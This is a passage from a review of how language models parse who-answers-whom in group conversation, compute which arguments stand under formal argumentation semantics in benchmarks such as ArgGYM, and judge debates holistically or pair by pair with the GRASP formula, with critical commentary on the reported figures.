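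GPT-5-mini also seems to do worse when more conversation comes before the new sentence. Its link F1 was about 0.70 with at most four preceding sentences, and it did reasonably well with up to 16, but its scores dropped sharply beyond 17. Li and Carenini suggest that the model mostly uses nearby sentences. However, their analysis pooled the three collections, and the longest contexts probably come mainly from the Minecraft collection, where conversations average about 40 utterances, compared with about ten in STAC and Molweni. The drop may therefore be partly due to other features of the Minecraft conversations.

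### A sitcom and the previous-line rule

In *DraDDP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 495 scenes (6,374 subtitle lines) from the first season of the sitcom *Friends*. They then tested five general-purpose models with a plain prompt. Three received only the text, and the other two also received the video.

| Model | Link F1 | Full F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.715 | 0.422 |
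| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.715 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, with video | 0.716 | 0.377 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with video | 0.682 | 0.217 |
| Best trained parser, text only | 0.850 | 0.546 |

Among the language models, GPT-4o found the most links and Qwen3-235B had the best full F1. GPT-4o named the right relation for only 46% of the links it identified correctly. Qwen3-235B did so for 59%, close to the trained parser's 64%, so most of its shortfall in full F1 comes from errors in identifying links.

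Liu and colleagues describe these as the most advanced large models available, but all five date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The link scores need to be compared with a simple baseline, such as a program that always links a line to the one just before it. Liu and colleagues don't include one. In this collection, 82% of links go to the previous line, so if nearly every line responds to exactly one earlier line, the program would have a link F1 of about 0.82. That is higher than the scores of all five general-purpose models and only slightly lower than that of the best trained parser. The estimate is rough because the 82% describes the whole collection, while the scores describe a test set of 75 scenes.

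Their breakdown by number of speakers points the same way. The text parser in this table is a slightly weaker one, built on Qwen2.5.

| Speakers in the scene | Links to the previous line | Text parser, link F1 | Parser with sound, link F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 88.6% | 0.889 | 0.888 |
| Three to six | 80.2% | 0.808 | 0.832 |
| More than six | 78.1% | 0.799 | 0.875 |

The text parser's score follows the share of adjacent links almost exactly. Equal totals don't prove that the parser behaves like the simple rule, since it may be finding some distant links and missing some adjacent ones. But a high link score on such material is poor evidence that a parser can connect a reply to something said much earlier. The relevant figure for a non-linear debate would be F1 on the distant links alone, which Liu and colleagues don't report.

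Sound appears to help a great deal in the most crowded scenes, perhaps because tone of voice shows whom someone is addressing. However, only about 5% of scenes have more than six speakers, so the test set probably contains about four of them. Across all scenes, the parser with sound scored less than 0.01 higher on links.

In some scenes, the words are not enough to work out who is answering whom. In one, Rachel is on a private phone call while Ross plays a game with friends nearby. In the transcript, his line about something green comes straight after an emotional remark of hers, but it belongs to the game. The text alone gives little sign that there are two conversations.

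A Llama 3 parser trained on STAC drafted the labels for links and relations, and annotators corrected them while watching the video. This could favour parsers built on Llama 3, including the best text parser. To check for bias, Liu and colleagues had one group correct drafts of 50 scenes while another labelled the same scenes from scratch. The two groups agreed about as well as annotators did in general (kappa of 0.90 for links and 0.58 for relations), so any bias is probably small.

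### Omitted words and merged threads

People in conversation leave out what they expect others to fill in. Fan and colleagues give an example from STAC in which somebody requests a trade, the next line is about stolen resources, and then somebody says only "sorry". The word could be a refusal of the trade or an apology for the theft. Annotators chose the apology, but the parser labelled it an answer to the trade request. Omitted words accounted for 60% of such ambiguities in the researchers' analysis of STAC, and typing errors for 25%.

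To deal with this, Fan and colleagues trained a second model to rewrite unclear utterances. The parser makes ten predictions for each utterance. If no answer appears in more than half of them, the second model fills in the missing words and the parser runs again. This raised link F1 on STAC from 0.78 to 0.82 and full F1 from 0.63 to 0.69. The improvement on Molweni was smaller.

The editors of the jury play had done much the same by hand, so the models in the ranking experiment were never given a "sorry" on its own.

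Rewriting can also introduce errors, because filling in the missing words means choosing one reading. An early version of the rewriting model turned 6.2% of the parser's correct predictions into wrong ones. Further training, which rewarded rewrites that led the parser to the right answer, cut that share to 1.6%.

In *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) used rewriting to help a model write the next reply in a group chat. They argue that even strong models have trouble with such chats. When several threads are active at once, a model may mix up their contents or answer the wrong one. It may also misjudge whom a remark addresses when the speaker names nobody, or fail to connect a pronoun to the earlier message, written by someone else, that it refers to.

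These claims are plausible, but they rest on what the researchers call preliminary investigations, and the researchers report no error rates. As indirect support, they prompted GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to write replies in Ubuntu chats and compared them with a trained 8-billion-parameter model that used rewriting. On a 100-point measure of how many words a reply shares with the one a person really wrote, the two prompted models scored at most 15.5 and 15.8, and the trained model scored 17.8. A model can lose points on this measure by giving good advice in different words. The paper's standard prompt also gives the number of the message each remark answers. If the researchers used that prompt for this comparison, the models did not have to work out who was answering whom.

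Cao and colleagues trained a separate classifier to identify which earlier message each message answers. On two sets of Ubuntu chats, its accuracy rose from 75% to 84% and from 84% to 91% after the chats were rewritten. The training partly explains these gains, because it rewarded the rewriting model for making the same classifier more confident in the right answer. The gains don't show that a person would find the rewritten chats easier to follow.

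One failure in the paper shows how two threads can merge. A user asked where to get a touchscreen driver for a tablet computer. Another user asked about a tool that searches for hardware drivers and said it had found nothing. Somebody then remarked that their Lenovo X41 "worked out of the box", which answered the question about the tablet. The rewriting model expanded this to say that the Lenovo worked without any hardware-driver tool. The system then advised the second user to enable restricted drivers on a Lenovo X41, which that user had never mentioned.

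In a debate, the same error would cause an answer to one objection to be counted as an answer to another. Once the rewritten text states the wrong connection explicitly, a later reader can't tell from it that the original was ambiguous.

### From conversation to debate

Human annotators also disagree, mostly about relations. For links, their kappa was 0.72 on STAC, 0.91 on Molweni and 0.91 on *Friends*. For relations, it was 0.58, 0.56 and 0.60. Liu and colleagues attribute the high agreement on links to the many replies that come directly after the message they answer. Kappa and F1 are different measures, so these numbers aren't an upper limit on the models' scores. Li and Carenini acknowledge that they have no human scores on the models' task.

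Some of these disagreements would change an argument graph. In the first episode of *Friends*, Monica says that the man she is seeing is just someone from work. Joey replies that she is going out with him, so there must be something wrong with him. Some annotators labelled his reply a comment and others a contrast, and after discussion the group settled on a correction. The reply attacks Monica's statement if it is a correction, but might not belong in the graph if it is a comment.

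Other disagreements would make no difference. The draft parser most often mislabelled contrasts as corrections, and in a debate both would often count as attacks. A model with a full F1 of 0.4 could therefore recognise more or fewer than 40% of attacks and supports.

In STAC, contrasts and corrections together make up only 6.7% of relations, while question-answer pairs make up 24.2%, so a parser could mislabel every disagreement and lose only about 0.07 of its full score. The sitcom is somewhat closer to a debate, with contrasts and corrections making up 13.5% of its relations.

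Parsers also do worse on kinds of conversation they weren't trained on. The draft parser, trained on board-game chat, had a link F1 of 0.73 on *Friends*. Parsers trained on *Friends* reached 0.85, and the previous-line rule would reach about 0.82. The score of a parser trained on either collection might fall at least as much on a council meeting or a trial.

Formal debate may be easier in some respects, because debaters often name the person or point they are answering and speak in fuller sentences than players trading resources in a game. But they also make long speeches that answer several opponents at once. Someone has to divide such a speech into separate arguments before linking them, whereas these collections are already divided into short units.

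They also print the speaker's name beside each line, and none of the tests requires a model to report afterwards who held which position. A model could get every link right and still attribute an argument to the wrong side.

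## Deciding which arguments stand when the structure is given

The ranking experiment did not separate errors in reading the links from errors in weighing the arguments. Researchers can rule out misread prose as a cause by giving the model the structure in symbols. Models from 2024 often failed even then. The best model in a 2026 benchmark solved most such problems, and about four fifths of its failures were on problems that used one particular rule for comparing the strength of arguments.

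### How grounded semantics reaches a verdict

These tests mostly use grounded semantics as their answer key. It assigns its labels in rounds:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every argument whose attackers are all rejected.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. Any argument still without a label is undecided.

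In the bridge debate, the objections about cost (b) and flooding (d) attack the proposal (a), and the remark about tolls (c) attacks b. Nothing attacks c or d, so the first step accepts both. The second step rejects b because c attacks it, and rejects a because d attacks it. The proposal fails even though the remark about tolls answers the cost objection, because one accepted objection is enough to defeat a proposal.

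Now suppose a fifth person says that the site has never flooded (e). This contradicts d, so d and e attack each other.

| Argument | Label without e | Label with e |
|---|---|---|
| a. Build the bridge | rejected | undecided |
| b. It costs too much | rejected | rejected |
| c. There would be tolls | accepted | accepted |
| d. The site floods | accepted | undecided |
| e. The site has never flooded | – | undecided |

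Only c now has no attackers. It still defeats b, but then the procedure stops, because d and e attack each other and neither can be accepted until the other is rejected. Both stay undecided, and so does the proposal, whose status depends on theirs. QuAD can't score this version of the debate because d and e form a loop.

A person could break the deadlock either way, accepting c and d and rejecting the bridge if they believe the site floods, or accepting c, e and the bridge if they believe it doesn't. Both positions are coherent, since neither contains arguments that attack each other and each counters every attack from outside. Grounded semantics accepts only c. *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) defines the grounded set as the smallest complete set, where a complete set is a coherent position that includes every argument it defends. Preferred semantics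 takes the largest complete sets instead, and would return both verdicts on the bridge as alternatives.

Han and colleagues compute the grounded set in an equivalent way, starting with no accepted arguments and repeatedly adding every argument that the current set defends until the set stops growing. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), a proposal for a formal language for automated science, points out that each graph has exactly one grounded set and that a computer can find it in polynomial time, so the work stays manageable as graphs grow. Researchers can therefore generate thousands of problems and mark them without human judgement.

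### Labelling a bare graph

The simplest test is to give a model the list of attacks and ask it to label the arguments. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran this test on 2,000 randomly generated graphs of 6 to 25 arguments in *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation*. The arguments were only numbers, so the models had no content to weigh, and the prompts took them through the labelling procedure step by step. An answer counted as correct if it contained exactly the right set of accepted arguments.

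| Model | Share of graphs with the right accepted set |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 |
| Llama 3, after training on the task | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5, after training on the task | 0.97 |

GPT-4o, which was also tested in the ranking experiment, failed on nearly half the graphs even though it was given every attack and a description of what to do. Its mistakes can't have come from misreading a remark or from a disagreement over how good an argument was.

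Li and colleagues found four kinds of error in the models' working. Models cited attacks that were not in the graph, contradicted labels they had assigned earlier, stopped before the last round, or accepted an argument because they wrongly treated its attackers as defeated. Most of these are failures to keep track of the graph or of earlier steps. A single error can make the answer for a whole graph wrong, so GPT-4o did better on individual arguments than on whole graphs. Its labels had a Matthews correlation of 0.73 with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

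Random graphs are also harder in one respect than the debates in the ranking experiment, which were all trees. Random graphs can contain loops, and grounded semantics can leave an argument undecided only in a graph with loops.

The two trained models were small, but their scores suggest that size was not the main obstacle. Li and colleagues trained them on 60,000 graphs with the working written out, in steps such as "2 is attacked by 6, which is accepted, so 2 is rejected". To find out which part of the working mattered, they also trained versions on less of it, and tested every version on graphs of 26 to 35 arguments, larger than any in training. Qwen2.5 got 85% of these right after training on full steps, 72% after training on steps that gave results without reasons, and 68% after training on final answers alone. For Llama 3, the figures were 80%, 66% and 58%, so for both models most of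 the benefit of the written steps came from the reasons.

### Building the arguments first

People in a dispute usually offer premises and inferences rather than a list of attacks, so the listener has to work out which of them conflict. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) sets problems of this kind using ASPIC+, a formal system that builds arguments from premises and rules. The rules are either strict, meaning they hold without exception, or defeasible, meaning they normally hold but allow exceptions.

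ASPIC+ distinguishes three ways to attack an argument. Suppose somebody argues that drivers will pay tolls, so the tolls will cover the cost of the bridge. An opponent can undermine the argument by denying the premise that drivers will pay. They can rebut it by arguing for the opposite conclusion, for example that the tolls won't cover the cost because interest on the loan will use up the income. Or they can undercut it by objecting to the inference, since we can't conclude much about income from drivers' willingness to pay when there is a free road nearby. Some of these attacks fail if the attacking argument is weaker than its target, so each problem also includes preferences between premises and between rules.

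The models receive each claim only as a code. In one sample problem, a preference favours the opposite of mk7 over mk7, so mk7 is overruled. Rules lead from mk7 to lq8 and from lq8 to dv8, which is also overruled. Elsewhere, one rule supports ls2 and another supports its opposite. Neither prevails, so ls2 is undecided, and so is ik2, which depends on it. The model must report the status of six claims, and an early mistake about mk7 or ls2 would carry over to the claims that depend on it.

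The benchmark has twelve tasks. Six ask for analysis:

- translating a description into formal rules
- tracing the support for an accepted claim
- diagnosing why a claim fails
- giving the status of several claims
- judging claims under other semantics as well as grounded
- predicting which claims change status after an update

The other six tasks ask the model to add preferences, attacks, defences or counter-arguments to a set of rules so that particular claims stand or fall. The problems cover fifteen levels of increasingly rich structure and four ways of comparing the strength of arguments. There are two problems for each combination of task, level and comparison method, or 1,440 in total.

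Software computes the correct answers, and a second, independently written program matched it on every claim status in 11,400 checks. The doubts about starting weights and tied arguments in the ranking experiment therefore don't apply here.

### Fully right and mostly right

Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. They did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the results leave out much of the frontier. The main measure is the share of problems a model answers entirely correctly. The table shows five of the models, each at its best reasoning setting.

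| Model | All problems | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved none of the problems. More reasoning usually helped. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 61.5% at low effort to 82.4% at high effort.

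The researchers also give partial credit. A model that gets five of the six claims right in the sample problem earns 83 points out of 100, but the problem still counts as unsolved. The next table shows the share of fully correct answers on the analysis tasks, with the average partial credit in brackets.

| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into rules | 99.2% (97.5) | 67.5% (91.5) | 22.5% (64.1) |
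| Trace support | 85.8% (94.3) | 60.0% (60.1) | 50.0% (60.1) |
| Diagnose a failed claim | 57.5% (93.6) | 50.8% (88.2) | 39.2% (86.6) |
| Give claim statuses | 61.7% (97.1) | 34.2% (89.7) | 35.8% (88.7) |
| Judge under various semantics | 98.3% (99.8) | 15.8% (72.2) | 22.5% (82.2) |
| Predict the effect of an update | 86.7% (98.3) | 46.7% (83.0) | 15.0% (71.8) |

Which figure matters depends on the use. Qwen3.5-27B's 88.7 points on claim status might be enough for someone who wants a rough picture of a dispute. But if a decision depends on one claim, such as whether the bridge should go ahead, this average doesn't show whether the model got that claim wrong.

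Translation is the only task in the table that starts from sentences, and Gemini scores an impressive 99.2% on it. But the sentences come from templates and make clear which statements are premises, rules and preferences, so the task is more like reading a contract than following a council meeting.

### A rule for comparing strength

Gemini scored 57.5% on diagnosis, far below its 98.3% on the task with several semantics. The 57.5% is an average, and Gemini's results differed between two rules for deciding which of two conflicting arguments is stronger. The last-link rule compares only the last defeasible rule in each argument. The weakest-link rule takes into account weak points anywhere in the argument, including its premises. For example, if a careful calculation of toll income rests on a rumour about traffic, the rumour may determine which argument is stronger under weakest-link but has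 no effect under last-link.

| Fully correct answers | Last-link | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, diagnosis | 100% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, claim status | 96.7% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, diagnosis | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, claim status | 46.7% | 21.7% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly diagnosed all 60 problems under last-link, including those that involve reinstatement, so it has no general difficulty explaining why a claim fails.

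Extra reasoning did not improve Gemini's weakest-link diagnoses, which were 18.3% correct at low effort and 15.0% at high effort. This suggests a consistent misunderstanding more than carelessness. Gemini may have been applying last-link or its own interpretation of the rule. Switching the rule on the same theories changed the status of at least one claim in 101 of the 120 diagnosis problems, so a model using the wrong rule would fail on most of them. But Gemini correctly predicted the effect of an update in 78.3% of weakest-link problems, so it doesn't seem to get the rule wrong everywhere.

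The wording of the prompts may contribute to the gap. The sample prompts in the paper name the rule, as in "weakest-link elitist strength ordering", but don't define it. Prompts like these test knowledge of a technical term as well as reasoning. Repeating the test with the rule defined in the prompt would show how much of the gap remains.

Deveci and colleagues warn against concluding that weakest-link is simply harder, because DeepSeek's diagnoses show the reverse pattern and the two rules were tested on different problems. In a small matched test, they gave Qwen3.5-4B the same claim-status problems under both rules. On problems written for weakest-link, its success rate rose from 16.7% to 26.7% under last-link. On problems written for last-link, it fell only from 23.3% to 20.0% under weakest-link, which could be chance.

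### Long derivations and undecided claims

To find out why models fail, Deveci and colleagues examined 11,671 wrong answers to the analysis tasks from 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The sample included no Gemini models, so the findings describe the weaker systems. At least 82.6% of the answers contained a wrong judgement, and only six had the right content in the wrong layout. Another 10.4% were unreadable, cut off or missing. Formatting is a much smaller problem here than it was for DeepSeek R1 in the ranking experiment.

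Models' errors on the claim-status task cluster in certain problems, so the number of claims per problem doesn't by itself explain why models fail. A model that gets each claim right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all ten claims in a problem correctly only 35% of the time. In 45 of the 47 comparisons where models solved any problem at all, they gave fully correct answers more often than independent errors would allow. Either some problems are harder throughout, or one mistake leads to others, as it would with mk7 and dv8. The analysis doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

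The researchers then looked at which individual claims the models got wrong. Accuracy was lower for claims with longer derivations in 19 of the 20 combinations, and for undecided claims in 16. Asking about more claims did not lower accuracy in any combination.

It makes sense that undecided claims are difficult. A model can accept or reject a claim by pointing to an argument that settles it, but to call a claim undecided, it has to show that no such argument exists by finishing the whole procedure and recognising a deadlock. The new version of the bridge debate contains three undecided claims, and a reader keen to name a winner would get them wrong.

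These properties also account for much of the decline at later levels. Qwen3.5-27B answered 72.5% of claim-status problems fully correctly in levels 1–5 and 10.0% in levels 11–15, while its partial credit fell from 95.1 to 84.5. In eleven of the twelve tasks, a problem's level no longer had a detectable effect once the researchers controlled for structural features such as the length of derivations and the number of attackers. This is weak evidence that level has no effect of its own, because these features increase with level and the estimates are imprecise. For claim status, controlling for structure reduced the estimated effect of level by a little over half, and the remaining effect could be zero or as large as the original estimate.

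### Training a model to argue formally

Because software can check every answer, the same problems can also be used for training. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts new problems and receives a reward when the software confirms its answer. They tested it on 1,440 problems not used in training.

| Problems | Before training | After training |
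|---|---|---|
| All | 20.4% | 53.3% |
| Six construction tasks | 24.4% | 80.0% |
| Six analysis tasks | 16.4% | 26.6% |
| Levels 13–15, absent from training | 6.2% | 38.4% |

The model's improvement on levels it had never practised suggests that it learned more than the patterns in its training problems. But most of the gain came from construction tasks, in which the model changes a theory to make a claim stand or fall. It became good at these and only slightly better at analysis tasks, in which it judges which claims already stand. Construction may be easier to learn because any change that works is correct, while most analysis tasks have one correct answer.

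Success at construction also depends on the limits placed on an answer. In one pair of tasks, models must construct a counter-argument to the same claim in the same theory, but only one version allows new strict rules. Strict rules should make the task easier because they permit a shorter solution, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 86.7% without them and 60.0% with them. When Qwen3.8-27B reasoned more, its score on the version with strict rules fell from 50.8% to 11.7%. The scoring may explain part of this. It rejects any answer more than twice as long as the shortest known solution, so the length limit is tighter in the version with strict rules.

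Training improved accuracy on only some other tests. Accuracy rose by 1.1 points on BoardgameQA, where explicit preferences settle contradictions between sources, and by 1.4 on LogicNMR, which has rules with exceptions. The model already scored above 92% on both, so it had little room to improve. It gained 2.0 points on δ-NLI, which asks whether a new fact strengthens or weakens an everyday inference, partly because more of its answers were readable. Accuracy fell by 2.0 points on one set of yes/no questions from LogicBench about conclusions that new facts can overturn, and by 6.3 on the questions in that set about which rule takes priority. These results come from a single training run of one small model, so another run might give different results.

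Belief-R is closer to a debate, because it tests whether a model revises an earlier conclusion when new evidence requires it. The model scored 49.9% before training and 49.6% after, and in both cases it almost never revised a conclusion when it should have.

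## Judging a whole debate at once or pair by pair

People who want a model's view of a debate usually paste in the whole transcript and ask for a winner or a ranking. This is called holistic judging, and it requires the model to find the links between arguments, weigh the arguments and combine the results in a single answer. The alternative is to ask the model many small questions, such as whether one argument contradicts another, and combine the answers with a formula. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026) found in *GRASP* that different models agree far more on a ranking produced the second way. But that doesn't make the ranking right, and a much simpler formula would probably have produced most of the agreement.

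### Six judges and 300 machine-written debates

Five language models wrote 7,000 short arguments on 50 motions, such as breaking up technology monopolies or abolishing the minimum wage. In each of 50 "pool" debates, the models wrote 40 arguments independently of each other. In each of 250 "multi-turn" debates, one model argued both sides over ten turns, with access to the earlier turns, and produced 20 arguments. The prompts required a plain style so that eloquence would not sway the judges.

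The judges were six other models, mostly small and cheap: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-5.2 Chat and MiMo-V2-Flash. For holistic judging, each judge read all the arguments and ranked them. For GRASP, each judge read every ordered pair of arguments, one pair at a time, and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the first attacked the second. A 0 meant that the first argument either supported the second or was irrelevant to it. The formula then turned these ratings into a ranking.

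The table shows the average agreement between two judges, measured by Kendall's tau and by the share of their top three arguments that matched.

| Method | Tau, pool | Tau, multi-turn | Top three shared, pool | Top three shared, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 0.337 | 0.309 | 0.385 | 0.410 |
| Holistic, with the criterion defined | 0.393 | 0.064 | 0.208 | 0.251 |
| GRASP | 0.623 | 0.626 | 0.509 | 0.487 |

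Two judges put a random pair of arguments from the pool in the same order about 67% of the time under holistic judging and about 81% of the time under GRASP. The improvement is smaller at the top of the list, which is the part most users would look at. Two judges shared about 1.2 of their top three arguments under holistic judging and about 1.5 under GRASP.

The middle row tests whether the holistic judges disagreed only because they hadn't been told what to look for. Its prompt defined "structural sufficiency" as how well an argument withstands the attacks made in the debate, regardless of truth or style. Agreement rose a little on the pool debates but fell almost to zero on the multi-turn ones. Two other rewordings of the holistic prompt also lowered tau.

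The figure of 0.064 needs some caution because another result in the paper is impossible. The paper also measures how far each judge's ranking is from the consensus of all six. With the criterion defined, the worst judge on the pool debates was 3,597 swaps away on average, but two orderings of 40 items can differ in at most 780 pairs. Either some of these rankings were malformed or the calculation was wrong, and the same fault could have affected the multi-turn result.

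### The update rule

GRASP gives every argument a score of 1 and then recalculates all the scores, round after round, until they settle. The new score of an argument is

(1 + β × defence) / (1 + α × attack)

The attack term adds up the current scores of the argument's attackers, each multiplied by the strength of its attack. The defence term adds up the scores of the arguments that attack those attackers, each multiplied by the strengths of both attacks. In the main experiments, the attack weight α was 1 and the defence weight β was 0.6. The full rule also moves each score only 90% of the way to its new value in each round, which affects how the scores settle but not their final values. The paper's proof that the scores must settle covers only smaller weights than these, but they always settled in its tests on artificial graphs.

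In the original bridge debate, cost (b) and flooding (d) count against the proposal (a), and tolls (c) against b. Suppose every attack has full strength. Nothing attacks c or d, so they stay at 1. The cost objection has one attacker and no defender, so it scores 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. The proposal has two attackers, with scores of 0.5 and 1, and one defender with a score of 1:

(1 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.6 / 2.5 = 0.64

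| Argument | QuAD | GRASP, β = 0.6 | GRASP, β = 0.25 | GRASP, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. Build the bridge | 0.1875 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| b. It costs too much | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| c. There would be tolls | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d. The site floods | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two formulas use different scales, so only their rankings can be compared. GRASP ranks the proposal above the cost objection, while QuAD ranks it below. GRASP's ranking depends on the defence weight. The two arguments tie at a weight of 0.25, and any lower weight gives the same order as QuAD. Grounded semantics rejects both arguments, so it doesn't rank them.

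### Which order is right

Either the proposal or the cost objection could reasonably rank higher. The proposal has support and the cost objection has none, which favours the proposal. But each faces one unanswered objection, and the proposal also faces the cost objection.

The second line of thought matches the principle of strict counter-transitivity, which Bonzon, Delobelle and colleagues (2016) discuss in *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*. Under this principle, an argument should rank below another if its attackers are at least as numerous and as strong as the other's, and exceed them in number or strength. Here the flooding objection is as strong as the remark about tolls, and the proposal has an extra attacker, so the proposal should rank below the cost objection. GRASP with its usual weights violates this principle.

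That doesn't refute GRASP, since no formula can satisfy every principle that sounds reasonable. Bonzon and colleagues list pairs of principles that conflict. In one pair, the first principle ranks an argument higher if it has fewer attackers, and the second ranks it higher if its strongest attacker is weaker. These conflict when one argument has two weak attackers and another has a single strong one. In a five-argument example of this conflict, two published formulas ranked the argument with two weakened attackers higher, and two others ranked the argument with one strong attacker higher.

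With GRASP, as with QuAD and DF-QuAD, a ranking is correct only relative to a rule. On the bridge debate, GRASP's order has a Spearman's rho of 0.78 with QuAD's. Agreement between judges can't determine which rule to use either. When Misra and colleagues searched over settings, a defence weight of 0.25 gave an average tau of 0.624 and the usual weight of 0.6 gave practically the same result, although the two weights treat the bridge differently.

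One drawback of GRASP is that, with these weights, a debater could strengthen a claim by inventing a bad objection to it and then refuting the objection. Without the flooding objection, for example, the proposal scores 1.6 / 1.5, or about 1.07, which is higher than its score before anyone objected and higher than that of the remark about tolls, which nobody has attacked. People in the reinstatement experiments, by contrast, only partly restored a conclusion after it was defended.

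Misra and colleagues themselves count it as a mistake when an unattacked argument ranks below an attacked one. In their tests on artificial graphs, GRASP broke only 0.3% of the ranking conditions they set, so either this case rarely came up or they used a lower defence weight in those tests.

### Where the extra agreement comes from

The defence term seems to contribute little. When Misra and colleagues compared GRASP's rankings with the total attack on each argument, they found a Spearman correlation of about −0.96, so GRASP ranks arguments almost in order from least to most attacked. One variant of GRASP, which first rescales the attack scores, matches that order almost exactly, with correlations of −1.000 and −0.998. Judges using this variant still agreed at a tau of 0.604 on pool debates and 0.607 on multi-turn ones. Sorting arguments by total attack would therefore give nearly all the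 improvement.

Adding up many scores also reduces noise. In a pool debate, each argument's total is the sum of 39 scores. Suppose two judges' single scores correlate at only 0.05, because the judges slightly agree on which arguments are open to attack and the rest is independent noise. Their totals over 39 scores would still correlate at about 0.67. Holistic judges produce each ranking only once. A fairer comparison would have them rank the same arguments many times, presented in different orders, and average the results, but the paper doesn't include one.

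The judges' attack scores agreed more than in this illustration, and the correlations between two judges' full sets of scores were mostly between 0.55 and 0.95. But part of this agreement must come from the judges telling the two sides apart, since arguments on the same side seldom attack each other. In a case study of one 20-argument debate, each argument had 10 or 12 attackers, which is about the number of arguments on the other side.

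Misra and colleagues tested how much the attack scores capture beyond which side an argument is on. They took 12 pages of human writing from iDebate, a site where each point comes with a counterpoint written to answer it, and had six judges score every pair of arguments. The real counterpoints received an average attack score of 0.756, against 0.382 for the other arguments on the page. The scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.829. A judge that recognised only which side each argument was on would reach 0.75, because half the other arguments on each page are on the counterpoint's side and would get the same score.

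The judges' scores therefore reflected more than whether each statement was for or against, but they didn't identify replies reliably. The true counterpoint was rated the strongest attacker for only 23% of points, and among the five strongest for 67%. GRASP uses how strongly two statements conflict, not whether one replies to the other, so it avoids the errors that discourse parsers make in finding reply links. In the pool debates, the statements were not written as replies to one another.

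Holistic judges may also have disagreed because the arguments differed little. Capable models wrote all of them to the same template and at similar length. Two careful people might not agree well on a ranking of 40 such arguments either, but no people ranked them.

### Agreement without accuracy

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested this on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. If models share habits in what they count as an attack, GRASP will produce a stable ranking that reflects those habits.

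Some of GRASP's most unanimous choices are strange. In a pool debate about giving young people's votes extra weight, one argument claims that secure voting systems based on blockchain could handle unequal votes. All six judges ranked it in the top three under GRASP. Under holistic judging, none ranked it above 17th, and three ranked it 38th or 39th out of 40. Misra and colleagues present it as an argument whose importance emerges from its position in the graph. A less flattering explanation is that it scored well because it misses the main dispute, so hardly anyone had a reason to contradict it. Whether the votes can be counted securely has little to do with whether young people deserve more of them, and the argument's 17 attackers had a mean strength of only 0.17.

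The researchers say that GRASP does not measure truth or persuasiveness. They support the claim about persuasiveness with debates from an online archive where people voted on which side was more convincing. GRASP's scores predicted the winner in 49.3% of 5,717 debates, and the gap between the two sides' scores had essentially no correlation with the margin of victory (−0.009). Always choosing the Con side would have been right more often, since it won about 59% of the debates in the filtered collection.

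This test is weaker than it looks because the attack scores came from RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained to spot contradictions, rather than from the six judges. The program also summed the scores on each side, which rewards a side for making more arguments. The result could mean that GRASP's rankings are unrelated to what people find convincing, or only that these graphs were poor.

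Judging pair by pair also requires far more judgments. A debate with 20 arguments has 380 ordered pairs, and one with 40 has 40 × 39 = 1,560. Over the 300 debates, each judge had to score 173,000 pairs, compared with 300 holistic rankings. Misra and colleagues suggest filtering out unpromising pairs, but that would bring back the problem of finding the links.

### Single speeches and human raters

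Holistic judging looks better where there are human ratings to compare against and no graph to follow. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening for its side. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and older automatic systems produced the rest, some by combining arguments that people had written. Twenty-three language models then rated the speeches with nearly the same instructions as the people.

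The best models agreed with individual human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other, and Qwen2.5-72B slightly exceeded that level. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did badly. Among the rest, more capable models were not always better judges. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen matched individual raters better than GPT-4o did, and the reasoning model o3 matched the average human ranking poorly. Asking for a short justification before the score helped most of the larger models a little.

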